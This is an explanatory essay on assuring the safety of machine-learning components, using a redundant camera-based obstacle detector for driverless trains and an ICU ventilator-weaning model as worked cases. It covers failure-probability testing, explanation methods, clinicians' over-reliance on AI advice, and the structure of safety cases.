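*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) extends the assessment but excludes trains with dangerous goods, which would still need a driver to control or at least supervise them. The limit doesn't apply to passenger trains either. The German project safe.trAIn, for example, is about driverless regional trains and needs a limit that accounts for their passengers.

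Both studies cover speeds up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

The detector consists of three modules with two channels each. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. In each module, a simple program called a voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and signals a fault if the two disagree for long. A second voter brakes the train as soon as the three modules disagree. An obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it.

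Letting any one channel stop the train increases false alarms. Suppose each channel processes ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one image per million. The six channels would then stop the train needlessly about every four and a half hours. Engineers could require several alarms in a row, but the train would then react later to real obstacles.

### Dividing the images into classes

The first step is to divide all the images in which the network detects an obstacle into equivalence classes. Two pictures of cars, for example, belong to the same class if some gradual series of changes turns one into the other and the network detects an obstacle at every point along the way. Otherwise, they belong to different classes.

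The network turns an image into a number z between 0 and 1, where z = 1 means "obstacle". The length of a path between two images is the total change in z along it. Two obstacle images are in the same class if a path of length zero connects them.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose finding such paths by working back from the output through the network's layers. This shows the directions in which the pixels can change without changing z. The calculation requires the network's weights. It also requires smooth functions. Many networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. An assessor would have to check that the smoothed network gives the same outputs as the one installed on the train.

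The conventional channel is easier to analyse, because testers can form its classes from the paths through the code, as with any ordinary program.

Peleska and colleagues subdivide the network's classes by the type of obstacle and by whether the output is right. One class might contain cars that the network recognises, and another cars that it misses. A third might contain cars that it mistakes for people, and a fourth might contain empty tracks on which it reports an obstacle. Separating missed cars from misidentified ones is useful because the train still brakes for a car that the network mistakes for a person.

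These classes need not match anything a railway engineer would recognise. A path from an image of a car to an image of a fallen tree may run through meaningless patterns that the network also labels as obstacles, which would put the car and the tree in one class. In the extreme case, all obstacle images form a single class, and a tester could cover it with one picture.

### The coupon-collector test

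The next step is to check whether the network misses some kind of obstacle because it lies outside all these classes. Gleirscher and colleagues adapt the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets somebody has to buy to get every card in a series. Here the packets are randomly chosen pictures of obstacles, and the cards are the classes.

If class i has probability pᵢ, the average number of pictures needed to see every class at least once is:

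E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₗx))] dx

If three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of obstacles, it takes an average of 6.7 pictures to cover all three. That average is not enough for a test because many collections take longer, so the testers repeat the collection many times to find a number that is nearly always enough. In this example, 15 pictures cover all three classes at least 95% of the time.

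The testers then suppose that they have overlooked a fourth class, which makes up 1% of obstacles and which the network misses. The average number of pictures they must draw to find an obstacle from this class rises to 100, and the number that gives them a 95% chance of finding one rises to 299. If they draw 299 pictures and the network misses no obstacles, they can state with 95% confidence that no overlooked class that the network misses makes up 1% or more of obstacles.

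However, the formula for failure-free tests also gives 299 pictures for a failure probability of 1%, so knowing the three other classes does not reduce the number needed. Gleirscher and colleagues reject plain random sampling because very small probabilities require too many pictures, but their own test has the same problem, since it can only reveal an overlooked class if one of that class's pictures is drawn. With either method, ruling out a class that makes up one obstacle in a million takes about three million pictures.

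The class analysis can still show that the sample has reached every known class, which a count of passed tests cannot. Peleska and colleagues also use it to estimate the miss probability cautiously. They add the probability of an undetected class to the measured value, as if the network missed everything in that class.

Both methods draw their pictures from a database, so neither can show that the network misses mattresses if the database contains none.

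Ordinary sampling would be enough to test each channel in this design. In the calculation, a channel may miss up to 4% of obstacles. If a channel misses 360 of 10,000 independent obstacles, testers can state with 95% confidence that its miss probability is below 4%.

### Comparing the pixels behind each output

Gleirscher and colleagues then use explanations as evidence that the two channels in a module fail independently. They propose using the method behind DeepCover, which looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the channel's output.

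Peleska and colleagues hope to find that the two channels reach correct results for different reasons. One might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, so one channel might detect a car that the other misses.

For each test picture, the testers mark the pixels that each channel needed. They then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets overlap more or less than chance would predict. If the test finds a dependence, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure.

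For example, suppose that in 1,000 pictures the network needs a particular image patch in 300 and the conventional channel needs it in 200. If the two channels' reliance on the patch were independent, both would need it in about 60 pictures.

| | Conventional channel needs the patch | Conventional channel does not |
|---|---|---|
| Network needs the patch | 80 (60 expected) | 220 (240 expected) |
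| Network does not | 120 (140 expected) | 580 (560 expected) |

For each cell, the tester squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The four results add up to 11.9. If the channels' choices were independent, the sum would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the tester concludes that they are related.

With only 100 pictures in the same proportions, the sum would be 1.19 and the channels would pass. So a pass may mean only that the sample was too small to reveal the dependence.

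A more basic problem is that two good channels should both use pixels from the obstacle, so the pixels they need will be on the same side of the image as the car. A large enough test would then find a dependence even if one channel used only wheels and the other only grilles. Comparing parts of the car instead of positions in the image would be more informative, but somebody would have to label the parts.

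The explanations also mostly describe pictures where the channels detected the obstacle, while the safety argument is about pictures where they missed it. DeepCover starts from a blank image, which presumably already gives "no obstacle", so its explanation of a miss would contain no pixels.

Even a reliable comparison would not be enough, because channels can use different pixels and still fail together. A car without lights at dusk may be so dark that one channel cannot find the wheels and the other cannot find the grille.

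Explanations are more useful here when they show that both channels rely on the same features. If both need the wheels to recognise a car, engineers have good reason to test them on cars whose wheels are hidden.

### Combining the results in a Markov model

The fourth step models the channels and the voter as a continuous-time Markov chain, a system that moves between states at given average rates, where the next move depends only on the current state. In each cycle, both channels receive an image, interpret it and send their results to the voter. Each stage can go wrong with a stated probability.

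A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up the probabilities of every sequence that ends with an overlooked obstacle and no fault signal. It also counts cases in which fog or a covered lens spoils the images and the module does not detect the problem. Gleirscher and colleagues leave the channels' miss probabilities as variables so that an engineer can put in measured values later.

The model confirms that sensor and voter faults hardly matter under their assumptions. The probability that a module misses an obstacle is then practically the product of its two channels' miss probabilities, and the rest is short arithmetic:

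| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | Assumption | 0.04 |
| Both channels in a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| Hourly rate with one module | 2/24 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hourly rate with three modules | 2/24 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

As before, 2/24 stands for two obstacles or periods of poor images a day. The paper miscalculates the rate for one module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but this does not affect the final result, which comes directly from 0.0016. For a rule in the railway standards, the rate for one module must also be below 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the correct value is below this limit.

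Another range in the paper looks wrong. For channels that miss between 2% and 10% of obstacles, the paper gives a module probability between 0.0016 and 0.005, but multiplying the channels' probabilities gives 0.0004 to 0.01.

An assessor should also check whether the 0.04 is the probability of a miss per processing cycle or per approach. Peleska and colleagues use a similar value, 0.05, for each processing cycle, and assume ten cycles a second. But the hourly rate calculation multiplies the miss probability by the number of obstacles, so 0.04 has to be the probability that a channel misses an obstacle during the whole approach. Engineers cannot convert a per-cycle probability into a per-approach one, or the reverse, without knowing how often a channel that misses an obstacle in one image also misses it in the next.

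The calculation covers only obstacles within the detector's range. A separate calculation has to show that the train can stop within that distance.

### What shared causes do to the result

If the six channels were independent, each could miss 10% of obstacles and the train would still meet the limit. That is a very low standard for a safety-critical detector, which shows how heavily the safety argument relies on the channels being independent.

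Suppose a small share of each channel's misses has a cause that makes all six channels miss at once. The hourly rate from this cause alone is 2/24 × 0.04 × that share.

| Share of misses common to all channels | Dangerous misses per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 300 times below |
| 0.003% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | at the limit |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 times above |
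| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 330 times above |
| 10% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 3,300 times above |

The design can therefore tolerate only about one common miss in every 33,000 misses by a channel. Improving the channels would help much less than removing the common cause. If each channel missed 2% of obstacles instead of 4%, and 1% of those misses were still common to all six, the rate of common misses would only halve.

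The channels can all miss the same obstacle too often even without a common flaw. In an invented example, 10% of encounters happen at dusk. Each channel misses 31% of obstacles at dusk and 1% at other times, which averages 4%. Within each condition, the channels fail independently. At dusk, all six miss the same obstacle with probability 0.31⁶, or about 0.0009. This gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, 74 times the limit, even though the channels all work differently.

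Gleirscher and colleagues expect the cameras to detect dense fog from consecutive images that look the same and show no shapes, and snow or a sandstorm from images that turn into random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train makes an emergency stop. But lighter fog can hide a person 300 metres away while leaving the rails visible. The images still contain shapes, so this check may not detect the fog.

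To support the limit at 95% confidence by testing directly for a common cause, testers would need about 2.5 million encounters in which at least one of the six channels found the obstacle. At two encounters a day, this would take 30 million hours, the same as testing the complete detector as a black box. The pixel comparison was attractive because it seemed to avoid the need for so much testing.

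A much smaller test is still worthwhile. Suppose testers run all six channels on the same 10,000 independent encounters. If 1% of each channel's misses were common to all six, testers would expect four encounters that every channel misses, and would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If the channels failed independently, even one would be almost impossible.

The same recordings would reveal the dusk problem. If the channels failed independently, any two of them would both miss about 16 of the 10,000 obstacles, but in the dusk example they would both miss about 97. The testers could look at those 97 pictures to find out what they have in common.

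Smaller common causes of failure could remain even if testing found no obstacle that all six channels missed. With no such misses in 10,000 encounters, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is still 250 times the limit.

Adding radar or lidar would remove some common causes, but the Bremen group is inconsistent about whether this is necessary. Both papers conclude that cameras alone can meet the limit, but Peleska and colleagues also write that no available technology is reliable enough on its own and that obstacle detection needs several. The sensitivity to common causes supports the more cautious view that several technologies are needed.

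### Whether the class analysis works for real detectors

Wiesbrock doubts that this way of dividing up images can be applied meaningfully to more complex recognition systems. Wiesbrock cites the follow-up by Peleska and colleagues, but the doubt also applies to the original assessment because the two class analyses are closely related.

The mathematics assumes that the network's output can be reduced to one number indicating whether an obstacle is present. Detectors in the YOLO family instead produce a list of labelled boxes, so someone would first have to decide when two lists count as the same output. If a person's box moves by five pixels, the images should probably stay in the same class, but if it moves far enough, it no longer covers the person.

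The number of classes could also become unmanageable. The coupon-collector test requires every class to appear at least once, so its length depends mainly on the rarest class. If the analysis produced 100,000 equally common classes, a single complete collection would take about 1.2 million pictures on average.

Wiesbrock also objects that the follow-up assumes complete and representative training and validation data. If that assumption holds, the method estimates how many tests are needed more accurately than treating the network as a black box does. Wiesbrock's probabilistic ontologies describe the railway instead of the network.

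### What KI-LOK found with real detectors

KI-LOK ran trained networks, whereas the Bremen assessment used assumed error rates. KI-LOK's experiments show how safeguards around a network behave in practice, but they concern railway signs and signals rather than obstacles, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, added a simple check to three sizes of YOLOv8. After the network finds a sign, a conventional program searches that part of the image for two shapes of similar size and orientation, then checks the pair's angle. A horizontal pair means "stop", while a diagonal or vertical pair allows the train to pass.

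They tested the check on 28,283 artificial pictures containing 43,638 signs:

| YOLOv8 size | False detections without check | With check | Share of signs found without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The check removed nearly all false detections but also rejected some correct ones. That trade-off is reasonable if the main danger is a false "proceed" signal, but it would be wrong for an obstacle detector, where the dangerous error is a missed obstacle. The program can check signs only because their shape is known in advance, and nobody can write a similar rule for everything that might lie on a track.

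Even without the check, the networks missed 39% to 48% of the signs. The pictures were deliberately difficult, with noise, blur and very small signs, so the miss rate on a real line could be much lower. But engineers cannot assume that it would be as low as 4%. Six independent channels that each missed 40% of obstacles would produce 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour, a million times the rate in the Bremen calculation.

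The project then tested how the check works with a second safeguard. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) connected a real YOLOv8 network to a mathematical model of a train in a shunting yard. The second safeguard uses a map of the signals to ignore detections where no signal stands, and to stop the train if the network detects no signal where the map shows one.

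They simulated 500 runs for each combination. A run ended when a dangerous situation occurred or the train could go no further.

| Safeguards | Distance travelled | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Image check | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Signal map | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% |

Without safeguards, the network kept reporting stop signals that did not exist, so the train hardly moved and was therefore perfectly safe. A safety figure for a detector thus needs to be accompanied by a measure of useful work. This also applies to the six-channel design, which could raise many false alarms.

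These percentages do not estimate the risk on a real railway. The simulation used video stills matched to the train's position. It also changed the surroundings in about a quarter of its steps, for example by switching a signal, which is probably far more often than they would change on a real line.

Comparing the rows shows that adding the image check to the signal map made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to signals that changed from "proceed" to "stop" as the train approached. The network recognised the new stop signal, but the image check wrongly rejected it. The signal map no longer intervened because the network had already found a signal there, and the train drove past the stop signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the image check, 80.4% of runs were safe.

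In the runs, using the two safeguards together was less safe than using either one alone, and the recorded sequences of events showed why. Multiplying their failure probabilities would have predicted that the combination was safer.

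## A worked case: explanation in clinical decision support

On the driverless freight train, only the other detection channels can make up for a missed obstacle. In a hospital, an AI component usually advises a clinician, who can reject the advice. Explanations can then also help the clinician notice when the advice is wrong.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, by Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), the worked case is a model that advises intensive-care staff when a patient is ready to come off a mechanical ventilator. Staff who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while leaving it in too long causes the patient more discomfort and raises the risk of complications such as pneumonia.

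### The data and the model

The model comes from *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021). They started with 8,860 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and kept 2,299.

Most of the excluded patients, 4,643, had a missing or clearly wrong value for at least one of the model's 25 inputs. The researchers also left out about 1,500 patients who died in hospital, 137 who spent less than eight hours on the ventilator, and 249 whose extubation (removal of the breathing tube) failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours.

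A convolutional network takes hourly records of the patient's condition and treatment, including heart rate, blood gases, level of sedation and ventilator settings, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 is a recommendation to keep the patient on the ventilator for the next hour. In a test on 231 other patients, the network's accuracy was 86%. Its precision was 82%, meaning that 82% of its predictions that a patient was ready to come off the ventilator were correct. Its recall was 86%, meaning that it correctly classified 86% of the cases in which the patient was ready.

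The test oracle here is what the hospital's staff did. If they removed a tube three hours later than they could have, identifying the earlier time does not raise the model's score.

The test set also contains no patients whose extubation failed, although they made up about one in eleven of the otherwise usable adult records. Premature advice could harm these patients most, and nobody at the bedside knows in advance who they are. The test therefore does not match the operational profile.

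### Choosing a neural network over a readable model

Jia and colleagues hold that developers should prefer a readable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ready case above a random unready one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Their network reached 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and 0.808 for a decision tree, so they chose the network and planned to explain it afterwards.

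The 2021 figures raise a doubt about this comparison. For four of the five rival models in that paper, the AUC equals the recall to two decimal places. This would happen if the researchers had calculated those AUCs from yes-or-no outputs instead of scores and averaged recall over both classes. By the same calculation, the network's AUC would be about 0.86 instead of the reported 0.94, only slightly above logistic regression's 0.83. An assessor should ask for every model's AUC to be recalculated from its scores, because the case for using an opaque model depends on how much better it performs.

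### What the explanations showed

The first explanation method helped the researchers decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and their accuracy barely differed. The researchers picked a random test case on which the two networks disagreed. The network trained with the failed extubations had wrongly classified this patient as ready for extubation.

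To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one test case t would change if one training case z counted slightly more. This avoids retraining the network for every training case. The formula is:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive result means z increases the error on t.

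Three of the 15 most harmful training cases came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential cases from such patients, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers therefore excluded all patients with failed extubations from the training data.

That is weak evidence for the decision. If failed extubations made up about 10% of the training cases, three or more would appear among 15 cases chosen at random about 18% of the time. The analysis also covers only one test case. The medical reason is stronger. Some extubations fail because staff removed the tube too early, so a model trained on those records may learn to recommend removing it too early. Engineers could check the decision by counting how often each network gives premature "ready" advice on a test set that includes failed extubations.

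The second method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs as scores. The reference here had every input at its lowest value. Averaged over the data set, the most important inputs were the sedation score, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians and a published checklist supported this ranking. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero.

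The near-zero scores are weak evidence that the model ignores those inputs. An input at its reference value scores zero, as a black pixel does against a black baseline. One patient's spontaneous breathing rate was zero and so scored zero, although it was among the inputs that changed when the researchers looked for a different prediction. If the data code gender as 0 and 1, everyone coded 0 gets a zero score for gender, however the model uses it. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out in an average. To test gender's effect, engineers could change only the recorded gender in each case and count how often the advice changes.

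The third method produced counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman whom the model advised keeping on the ventilator, with a score of 0.93. The software found three sets of changes that would reverse the advice. The smallest sets changed five inputs, including a lower pressure setting and a successful breathing trial. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for this patient.

However, the search does not rule out that four changes would be enough. In the 2021 paper, undoing the change to blood oxygen pressure in a larger set of changes moved the score only from 0.168 to 0.169. That change was unnecessary, and some of the five may be too.

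### Where the results entered the safety argument

The researchers then drew up a partial safety argument, with each claim linked to its evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Status in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None in this paper | Left open |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | AUC comparison | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly supported |
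| The software is technically correct | None in this paper | Left open |
| The model performs well | AUC comparison | Supported |
| The advice rests on valid clinical factors | DeepLIFT ranking, literature and clinicians' review | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs more patients |

All of these support the top claim, that the model meets the requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". This requirement contains no number, so no test result could refute it. A testable version would limit how often, and by how many hours, the model may advise extubation too early.

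Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot establish safety by themselves. They do not consider their evidence enough to justify deploying the model, and they expect that clinical trials will often be necessary. No hospital had used the model in patient care when they wrote.

Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues object that explanations describe what a model does without showing that it is right. Jia and colleagues accept both points and reply that clinical judgement has to make up for these limitations.

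### Evidence before release and a safeguard in use

That reply works best before release, when engineers and assessors can spend days on a feature ranking, consult the literature and run further tests. A clinician at the bedside has perhaps a minute to judge one piece of advice about one patient. An explanation that passes every faithfulness test may still fail to stop this clinician from following bad advice, so its use as a safeguard needs separate evidence.

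The clinician first needs enough time to check the advice. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, lists time pressure among the main causes of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary information. An intensive-care doctor can usually examine the patient before removing a tube, but someone handling an emergency call has only seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work.

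The clinician also needs knowledge that does not come from the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

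Finally, clinicians have to reject wrong advice more often with the explanation than without it. High trust or satisfaction is not evidence of this. Neither is better average accuracy, which may rise only because the explanation persuades people to follow correct advice more often.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates the two effects. Adding written explanations increased the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them (odds ratio 0.91, 95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). The experiment therefore showed no sign of better error detection, although a small benefit is still possible.

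An earlier randomised trial with 457 clinicians had similar results. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with advice from a deliberately biased model. This advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. This gave clinicians the information they needed to distrust the model, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

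Physicians can find wrong advice harder to reject when a citation seems to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did.

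Every physician in that study saw the citations, so the study does not compare advice with and without them. The questions with convincing but wrong citations may also have been harder. Even so, the physicians were least likely to reject wrong advice when the evidence for it looked good.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the model had got wrong. Of these, two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The review also mentions an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

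### Calculating the residual risk

The catch rate is the share of wrong advice that the clinician rejects. The risk left over is then:

wrong advice followed = wrong advice given × (1 − catch rate)

If the ventilator model's precision of 82% is correct, 18 of every 100 "ready" recommendations are wrong. The table applies catch rates from the experiments above. These rates come from other tasks, so the results are only illustrations.

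| Situation | Catch rate | Wrong recommendations followed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the advice | 0% | 18 |
| Advice without explanation, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 40.0% | 10.8 |
| Advice with explanation, same experiment | 37.7% | 11.2 |
| No citation seems to support the advice, Chanda and colleagues | 92.0% | 1.4 |
| A citation seems to support it, same study | 34.8% | 11.7 |

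To bring the figure down to 1 in 100, clinicians would have to catch 94% of the errors. They would also have to avoid rejecting correct recommendations. If they rejected 10% of the 82 correct ones, about eight patients would stay on the ventilator unnecessarily. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI system's diagnosis reached the correct one in only 33 of 104 cases.

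The catch rate can also change when the model improves. Suppose nine of the 18 errors are obvious and nine are subtle, and clinicians catch 80% of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The overall catch rate is 40%, so 10.8 errors get through. If developers then eliminate the obvious errors, the model makes half as many errors, but the nine subtle ones still get through. An engineer who kept using the 40% catch rate would expect only 5.4 to get through.

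Following wrong advice does not always harm the patient. In the 2021 paper, the advice is meant to prompt a spontaneous breathing trial, in which staff reduce the ventilator's support for at least 30 minutes and watch how the patient copes. If this trial prevented 80% of the 10.8 premature extubations, about two would remain. The trial tests the patient directly, so it is a stronger safeguard than an explanation of the model.

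To have a good chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, researchers need nearly 400 independent wrong recommendations in each group. They also need a group without AI advice, because clinicians make some of the same mistakes on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI system in 56.9% of the relevant cases when they saw its suggestion, and in 40.4% when they did not.

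### Whether explanations reassure without informing

Critics argue that explanations make clinicians feel better informed without helping them detect errors. The review by Ud Din and colleagues provides some support for this view. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, while only two of the six safety tests found a benefit.

Eye-tracking suggests one way this happens. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check. Reading the explanation had apparently replaced part of their own checking. Users liked the explanations but accepted about as much advice as before.

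Defenders reply that most of these studies tested heat maps, and that other formats work better. Ud Din and colleagues describe one design that shows evidence for and against a diagnosis, and another that shows similar past cases. Both improved accuracy and reduced uncritical agreement, but they were tested with only 10 and 16 clinicians. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), the average accuracy of 51 dermatologists rose from 77.8% with AI advice alone to 81.0% with explanations added, but that average doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

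Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch, and that asking people to decide before they see the advice also helps.

The reply is a good reason to keep developing explanations for clinicians, but it does not justify counting an explanation as a safeguard until a trial has shown that the explanation raises the catch rate for that task and those users. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included a useful check, replacing the explanations in ten cases with scrambled ones without telling the clinicians. If clinicians are just as confident with scrambled explanations, then the explanations reassure them regardless of content.

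### A proposal for NHS safety cases

England's NHS has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case but do not specify what evidence about an AI model's reasoning these should include. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes five checkpoints that add explanations to documents the safety process already uses.

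| Checkpoint | Document | Evidence from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard identification | Hazard log | Rankings of the model's most important inputs, to reveal bias or over-reliance |
| 2. Validation and verification | Clinical risk management file | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical expectations |
| 3. Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Clinicians' review of whether the explanations are clear and usable |
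| 4. Risk control | Clinical safety case | A summary that links the findings to the remaining risks |
| 5. Monitoring after release | Surveillance plan and reports | Checks for changes in the explanations over time |

Gigiu illustrates the checkpoints with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. A SHAP analysis shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety officer records the hazard that the model may miss unusual cases of sepsis. The developers add data and retrain the model, and the new SHAP ranking looks more balanced.

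The example omits the most important test, a count of the unusual cases the model misses before and after retraining. The developers would need that count because a more balanced ranking doesn't show that the model misses fewer of them. Gigiu likewise treats explanations as supporting evidence that cannot replace tests of performance, bias and safety.

Nobody had tested the framework in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it in November 2025. Gigiu suggests a pilot in the AI Airlock, a UK programme for trying out medical AI under supervision, and recommends starting with lower-risk tools such as documentation support.

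A pilot could also make the third checkpoint stricter. Clinicians may find an explanation clear and still follow wrong advice, so the evaluation should include deliberately wrong recommendations, with and without the explanation. After release, hospitals could record the clinician's first decision, the AI system's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. These records would show how often the system's advice led clinicians to change a correct decision to a wrong one.

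## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

A safety argument has to connect each test result and each explanation to a claim, and to state what else must be true for the connection to hold. Suppose a railway wants an AI component to detect people on the track in a fenced depot. In this invented example, engineers could set out the argument like this:

- Top claim: in daylight, in this depot and at up to 40 km/h, the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in time for the train to stop.
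- Sub-claim 1: the detector meets this limit for people with high-visibility vests and, separately, for people without them. Evidence: 2,995 independent encounters with each group and no miss.
- Sub-claim 2: the test encounters resemble real ones. Evidence: a comparison of the test scenes with the depot's own records.
- Sub-claim 3: the detector does not depend on a cue that is common in the test scenes but may be missing later. Evidence: explanations that passed the checks for faithfulness, and paired tests of every suspected cue.
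- Sub-claim 4: the train runs the version that the engineers tested. Evidence: matching outputs from both versions on the same images.
- Assumptions: the labels are correct, and the brakes stop the train within the distance at which the detector must report a person.

Every sub-claim has to hold, so the doubts about each one can add up, as they do for the three sensor channels of BMW's example car. More evidence for one sub-claim doesn't support the others. For example, a second set of heat maps doesn't make up for failing to check the software version.

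### Counter-claims

An argument that lists only supporting evidence can look complete when it isn't, so the engineers should also write down why it might be wrong.

| Counter-claim | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The labellers overlooked the same people as the detector | Independent labels for a sample of the scenes |
| The explanation method cannot show this kind of shortcut | Its detection rate for planted shortcuts of the same kind |
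| The developers chose this version because it passed these tests | A log of all test runs, and a fresh sample |
| People in the depot will behave in ways nobody recorded | Monitoring in service and a separate safeguard, which reduce the doubt but do not remove it |

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls such counter-claims defeaters. The engineers must refute each one or show that the remaining doubt poses a negligible risk.

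Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a measurement from what it means. "None of 300 heat maps was centred on a vest" is a measured claim, and "The detector does not rely on vests" is the useful claim drawn from it. For a test, getting from the measured claim to the useful one is mostly arithmetic if the sampling conditions hold. For a heat map, this step depends on whether the method is faithful and whether its readers notice flaws, so most counter-claims about explanations concern it.

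### Patterns for building the argument

Engineers can start from a pattern, a reusable piece of argument they fill in for their own system. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides one for interpretability, or how well people can understand a model.

The engineers first have to decide why they need to understand the model. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, with one in which no accident is permissible and engineers need to predict the model's behaviour. To explain accidents, the depot operator would need stored images and a method that can explain a miss. To predict behaviour, it would need explanations before release and tests of the predictions based on them. The interpretability part of the argument should name the purpose, the method and the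 people who will read the results, and include evidence that these people can find planted flaws.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole safety case. It provides templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and a scheme for classifying each. For example, evidence can be empirical or mechanistic, and reasoning can be statistical or abductive (inferring the most plausible cause).

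In the depot case, the test record is empirical evidence, and the failure rate is a statistical inference from it. The step from a heat map to "the detector recognises people by their outline" is abductive. An assessor who sees that label knows to ask what else could have produced the heat map. Classifying evidence this way does not measure its strength, though. Lee and colleagues also designed their scheme largely for generative and agentic AI, and their case study is a system that evaluates government tenders.

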